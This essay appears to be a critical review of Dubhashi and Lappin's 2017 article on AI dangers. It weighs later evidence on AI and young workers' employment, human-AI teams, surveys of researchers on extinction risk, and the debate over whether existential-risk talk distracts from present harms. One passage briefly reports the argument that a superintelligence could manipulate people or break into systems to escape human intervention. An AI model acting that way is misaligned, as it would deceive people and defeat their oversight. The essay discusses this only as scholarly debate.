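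They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

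Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not call this a causal effect. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in the spring of 2022. In the firms the researchers could follow from 2018, young workers' employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap halves to 9 points once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Further controls for interest rates and remote work reduce it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The smaller gap could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates' employment, or that AI reduces employment mainly in graduate jobs.

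A Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026, a revision of a 2025 paper), gives more reason for doubt. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the technology arrived. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

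This is strong evidence that firms' adoption of chatbots did not cause the early decline. But the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much paid work. Comparing firms also can't detect an effect that reaches all of them, such as a general reluctance to hire beginners while employers wait to see what AI can do.

Newer American studies still disagree:

- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey up to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. The result was the same when they added graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.
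- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new jobs.
- Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, examined why unemployed Americans have been leaving unemployment more slowly since mid-2023. The slowdown was sharpest among workers with a strong attachment to the labour force in AI-exposed occupations, but that group is small and accounted for at most about a third of the total. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for roughly half.

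Economists at the Dallas Fed likewise see only a slight effect on overall unemployment. Unlike Kaymak, they trace the decline among young workers to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from college. In October 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

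Together, these studies make it plausible that AI has begun to close off some entry-level jobs. They contradict any claim that AI has already displaced workers on a large scale, a claim the article came close to making in 2017 when it described a sharply increasing trend. They can't refute the article's forecast for "the next few decades", because that period runs at least to the late 2030s and the payroll records end five months before the release of the model that scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

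### Dubhashi's case for an economic singularity

Some economists doubt that automation will cause lasting unemployment, arguing that displaced workers have always found other work. In *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*, Dubhashi tries to answer them by citing earlier warnings. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 of "technological unemployment", though he thought it temporary. In the 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that automation would make the Depression look like "a pleasant joke". Dubhashi calls these warnings "a bit ahead of their time", but that could be said of any prediction that has not yet come true. They give his argument little support, since the decades after Wiener wrote brought no such collapse.

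Dubhashi's answer to Polanyi's paradox has held up better. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and sceptics inferred that nobody could program a computer to do work that depends on such tacit knowledge. Dubhashi replied that machine learning doesn't need explicit rules, because it learns from examples. Language models have proved him right about that. But his conclusion that "no task will be immune" went beyond his evidence, which came from Atari and Go, games with exact rules and a clear score.

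Tacit knowledge also still seems to protect workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell for young people in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down, and grew faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. The economist David Autor had argued that automation also complements labour and so raises demand for it. Dubhashi describes this argument at the end of his paper and doesn't rebut it.

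### People and machines together

Dubhashi and Lappin hoped that teams of people and machines might reduce automation's harm to workers for a while. They gave the example of chess, where they said the strongest player was a human team using computers. That idea goes back to an online tournament in 2005, when two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. The claim was already doubtful by 2017, and chess programs have improved greatly since. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, almost every game now ends in a draw, so the human partner has little to add.

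Their other example was that a doctor working with IBM's Watson would diagnose better than either could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested the general idea in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, teams did better than people alone, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone. Teams tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the person and to underperform it when that was the AI, probably because people overrule good advice and accept bad advice. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, such as diagnosis, while tasks that involve creating content showed more promise.

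AI may now be much better at diagnosis than the physicians it would work with. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared an AI system with generalist physicians, who could ask questions and order tests, on simulated cases. On very hard cases the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it was right 80% of the time, against 47%. These figures don't cover physicians using the AI, and simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. But if the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds here, adding a doctor's judgement could make the diagnoses worse. Dubhashi and Lappin said that teamwork would not be enough to protect employment, and this evidence supports that claim more than their own examples did.

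### When narrow systems became general

Dubhashi and Lappin expected narrow programs to take people's jobs, but the systems that now compete for paid work are mostly general models. The more accounting, legal work and programming a single model can do, the more plausible the article's warning about jobs becomes, and the harder it is to claim that AI lacks the general ability from which superintelligence might develop.

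One can still accept the economic danger and doubt the danger from superintelligence. AI might take over most office work and then improve only slowly, perhaps because new ideas become harder to find, as Thorstad argues. But Dubhashi and Lappin offered no argument about the limits to further growth that applies to general models trained on unlabelled text. They argued mainly from how far AI still had to go, and that distance has shrunk. Programming best shows why the two dangers are hard to separate, because the skill that threatens software developers' jobs is also the one that OpenAI's researchers use to build the next model.

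## Surveys, experiments and the dispute over present harms

Besides making technical arguments, Dubhashi and Lappin appealed to the opinion of most leading AI researchers, though they cited no survey. Surveys from around that time suggest that many researchers doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, but few dismissed the danger altogether.

### What AI researchers expect

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had already surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including one drawn from the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They asked respondents to assume that machines would someday match people in most professions, and to estimate how soon afterwards machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer among the most-cited authors was a 5% chance within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. A group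 from a conference on general AI gave 15% and 90%. Mainstream researchers were therefore more sceptical than enthusiasts, as Dubhashi and Lappin implied, but they still thought superintelligence as likely as not within thirty years of human-level AI.

In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They released the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), three months after Dubhashi and Lappin's article. Half of the respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct, and 29% gave it more than 60%. But the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction.

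A 5% chance of something like extinction is not exceedingly small. But the figure doesn't quite contradict the article, because it is conditional on human-level AI arriving and has no deadline, while Dubhashi and Lappin were writing about the foreseeable future. Researchers could agree with them that superintelligence was remote and still consider it dangerous.

Grace's project, AI Impacts, has repeated the survey several times. In the largest round, in 2023, it contacted about 20,000 authors from six leading AI publications and conferences, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey randomly assigned different versions of the question, and 1,321 people answered this one. *Views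 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts has since released a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

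For the newer *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the figures are 1% and 10%. The experts' estimates thus depend heavily on how fast AI will advance, a question Dubhashi and Lappin considered settled.

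Of the three deep-learning leaders whom Dubhashi and Lappin quoted, Bengio and Hinton have since become prominent in warning of extinction, while LeCun considers the probability effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

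### Are the answers worth anything?

Dubhashi dismissed such estimates as "gutestimates", with some justification, because nobody has a tested model for calculating the probability of extinction. People unused to thinking in probabilities may also say 5% when they mean something much smaller, though this doesn't explain as well why a large share of respondents said 10% or more.

But the objection also undercuts the article. If researchers' estimates are only gut feelings, then their agreement with Dubhashi and Lappin is no evidence that the probability of superintelligence is exceedingly small. Dubhashi could reply that he and Lappin were appealing to what researchers know about existing systems, but their claim was a forecast about superintelligence.

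A survey of researchers' gut feelings can still show whether most of them consider the danger negligible, even if those feelings are poor predictions. AI Impacts defends its work on this ground, saying that people had often assumed nobody in AI was worried and that the survey showed otherwise.

This defence works only if the respondents resemble the researchers who didn't respond. Thomas Dietterich, who had put near-term risks first in a 2015 viewpoint with Eric Horvitz, declined an invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. It also found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social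 effects of smarter-than-human machines.

A very small informal poll suggested to AI Impacts that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents, about 1,700 people, stayed away because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble those who took part, the median for all 20,000 people invited would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers received instead of the 50th, which would change little. The second assumption is the weak point, since 85% of those invited did not respond and nobody knows what most of them think. Self-selection can have a huge effect in other settings. At a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, for example, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50%.

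It is also unclear whether ignorance makes researchers complacent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may persuade people, or worried people may be more likely to study them. The AI Impacts result for people who had thought little about the subject suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not make people indifferent.

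*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at University College London, seems at first to support Dubhashi and Lappin. In answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. The researchers emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the final sample is only about 4% of those invited.

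O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts question for asking researchers to act as forecasters, which they think hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns. Their own question measures which concern researchers put first, but not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction may well be more worried about misinformation, which is already here. Only 3% put extinction first, but this doesn't show that the other 97% consider it improbable. The ranking doesn't support the article's choice of danger either, since only one respondent in fourteen put jobs first.

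### What Dubhashi and Lappin wrote next

Dubhashi and Lappin both kept their focus on present harms, which the 2017 article had limited almost entirely to jobs and inequality. In *Can Universities Combat the 'Wrong Kind of AI'?* (2022), another viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM*, Dubhashi criticised excessive automation. The phrase in the title comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who use it for AI that replaces workers while creating little new work for them. It implies that there is also a right kind and that people can choose between them. The 2017 article had treated automation more as something governments could only respond to.

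In *Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models* (*Journal of Logic, Language and Information*, 2023), Lappin rejected the view that these models are merely "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability and understand nothing. He argued that this view underestimates the subtle patterns they can infer from data. His scepticism about superintelligence therefore does not come from a belief that language models are trivial. He also described limits in how they learn and warned about a few companies' control over the technology.

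Lappin's 2025 book, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, keeps the article's division between imagined and real dangers but adds many more real ones. According to a Taylor & Francis announcement, *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, he sets aside fears of superintelligent machines as having no basis in the engineering of current systems. He worries about monopoly, noting that companies produced 32 major machine-learning models in 2022 and universities only three. He also discusses the electricity, water and toxic chemicals that AI requires; biased decisions in healthcare, hiring and finance; disinformation; and the use of copyrighted work without permission.

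The book also proposes policies, which the article did not. Lappin wants international regulation of technology companies, possibly enforced through trade agreements. He would require companies to list the material they train their systems on and to get copyright holders' consent. He also calls for public investment in services and other employment for people who lose their jobs. None of these proposals depends on his being right about superintelligence. He still dismisses it because of the state of current engineering, the part of the 2017 argument that later developments have weakened most.

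### The distraction argument

Dubhashi and Lappin argued in print that governments should deal with job losses first, because they are closer and better understood. Many later critics have made a stronger claim, the distraction argument, that talking about existential risk makes it harder to deal with present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

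The two claims need different evidence. Someone could show that present harms deserve priority by comparing how likely, severe and preventable the dangers are. The distraction argument is causal, so it requires evidence that concern about one danger has reduced efforts to address another.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers, made a careful case for it in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They were responding to a statement by the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In their view, "prioritizing existential risk may impair our ability to mitigate known risks", such as surveillance, manipulation and economic disruption. They describe three ways this could happen:

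- Attention: people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so a dramatic danger can crowd out ordinary ones.
- Funding: money for research is limited, and whatever goes to one problem is unavailable for another.
- Regulation: governments pass only so many laws, and laws written with superintelligence in mind may suit present problems badly. Limits on releasing AI models openly, for example, might keep a dangerous system from spreading but also protect monopolies and reduce transparency.

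Richards and colleagues do not want all research on existential risk to stop. They compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty, however improbable, outweighs everything else. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on infinite losses, but not to expected-loss calculations with finite losses, where the dispute is over the probability.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse the distraction argument premise by premise. As they reconstruct it, the first step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for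 the first step. ChatGPT, for example, could explain the surge in both investment and worry. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 while signing several on deepfakes and other current problems.

The California example shows that lawmakers can act on present harms while discussing remote ones, but not whether they would have passed more laws on present harms if nobody had raised catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

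Swoboda and colleagues also examine two related arguments. The first is that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as carelessness and malice, so it is enough to work on those. They reply that finding out which failings matter may itself require studying extreme scenarios. The second, which Richards and colleagues also make, is that humanity will have many chances to intervene, because a superintelligence would depend on people for power stations, chips and data centres until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could manipulate people or break into the systems it needed. They think the best chance to intervene comes before anyone builds one, but that competing companies may fail to recognise the moment or to cooperate.

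### Testing for distraction

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

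As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. The only result suggesting that the headlines distract people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where they lowered ratings of the impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found a small, non-significant increase. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

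This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. It can't settle the versions of the argument about funding and regulation, because participants can give every danger a high rating, but a funding body with a fixed budget or a legislature with time for one AI bill must choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions right after a single exposure, whereas critics worry about years of news coverage and lobbying.

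In another message test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about harms close to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, raised concern about AI among 1,063 people more effectively than messages about extinction. If that finding holds, campaigners who want action on existential risk have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

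### Allies or opponents

Häggström, who opposed Dubhashi and Lappin in 2017, took up the distraction argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). By AI ethics he means work on present harms such as bias and threats to privacy, and by AI safety work on existential risk. He points out that more attention to one field means less for the other only if the total is fixed. For example, if safety's funding grows from 20 units to 40 while the total stays at 100, funding for ethics falls from 80 to 60. But if the publicity also raises the total to 130, funding for ethics rises from 80 to 90.

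Which of these happens is an empirical question. Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew considerably in 2023 after two open letters had put existential risk in the headlines. ChatGPT's success could have increased interest in both subjects, so Häggström rightly treats the finding as preliminary, but it makes it hard to argue that AI ethics has clearly lost attention or resources.

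Häggström argues for an alliance because both fields want companies to proceed cautiously and both face opposition from accelerationists, who see regulation as the main threat to progress. The fields also share a technical problem. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that companies that can't stop a chatbot from producing racist abuse don't know how to control their AI, and that the same failure would be more dangerous in a more capable system. Émile Torres, a critic of the safety movement, objects that safety advocates and accelerationists have common roots and would join forces once they believed the control problem was solved. Häggström concedes that the behavior of the leading AI companies' heads gives this objection some support, since they signed a warning about extinction and then kept racing ahead.

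By 2026 he had come to doubt that the two camps of AI critics could work together. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, he argues that they disagree about why AI is dangerous. One camp thinks it isn't intelligent enough, and so discriminates, makes things up and fails when people rely on it. The other, which includes Häggström, thinks AI is quickly becoming too intelligent. He accuses the first camp of helping the technology companies by playing down what AI can do.

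This division fits Dubhashi and Lappin less well than it fits Alan Bundy, who warned in 2017 of machines that are too dumb. A machine takes an accountant's job because it does the work well enough, and Häggström himself counts the labour market among the second camp's concerns. The bias and disinformation that concern Lappin fall on both sides, since a biased hiring program is faulty but a convincing deepfake works as intended. People who disagree about superintelligence may therefore still agree that AI's competence makes it dangerous, which leaves more room for cooperation than Häggström's two camps suggest.

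Häggström also complains that the first camp seldom offers arguments. Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, offers some in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which restates the article's position in stronger terms. He calls existential risk an ideological distraction from the concentration of wealth and computing power, and separates "observable" risks such as job displacement from "speculative" ones such as superintelligence. He writes that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one, that people still design and direct AI research, and that progress costs more each year. By his figures, between 2020 and 2025 annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

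The test scores are weak evidence, because MMLU has a maximum of 100% and gains must shrink as models approach it. The absence of an intelligence explosion so far is better evidence, but mainly against predictions that one would have begun by now. El Louadi claimed in November 2025 that people control every stage of AI research. That claim is weaker now, because AI agents complete a large share of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate to them.

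El Louadi's distinction between observable and speculative risks is less clear than it looks. Under observable risks he lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which, like Frey and Osborne's 47%, is an estimate of what AI might do. Large-scale job loss may be a much better supported forecast than extinction, but to show that, he would have to compare the evidence for each instead of just calling one observable and the other speculative.
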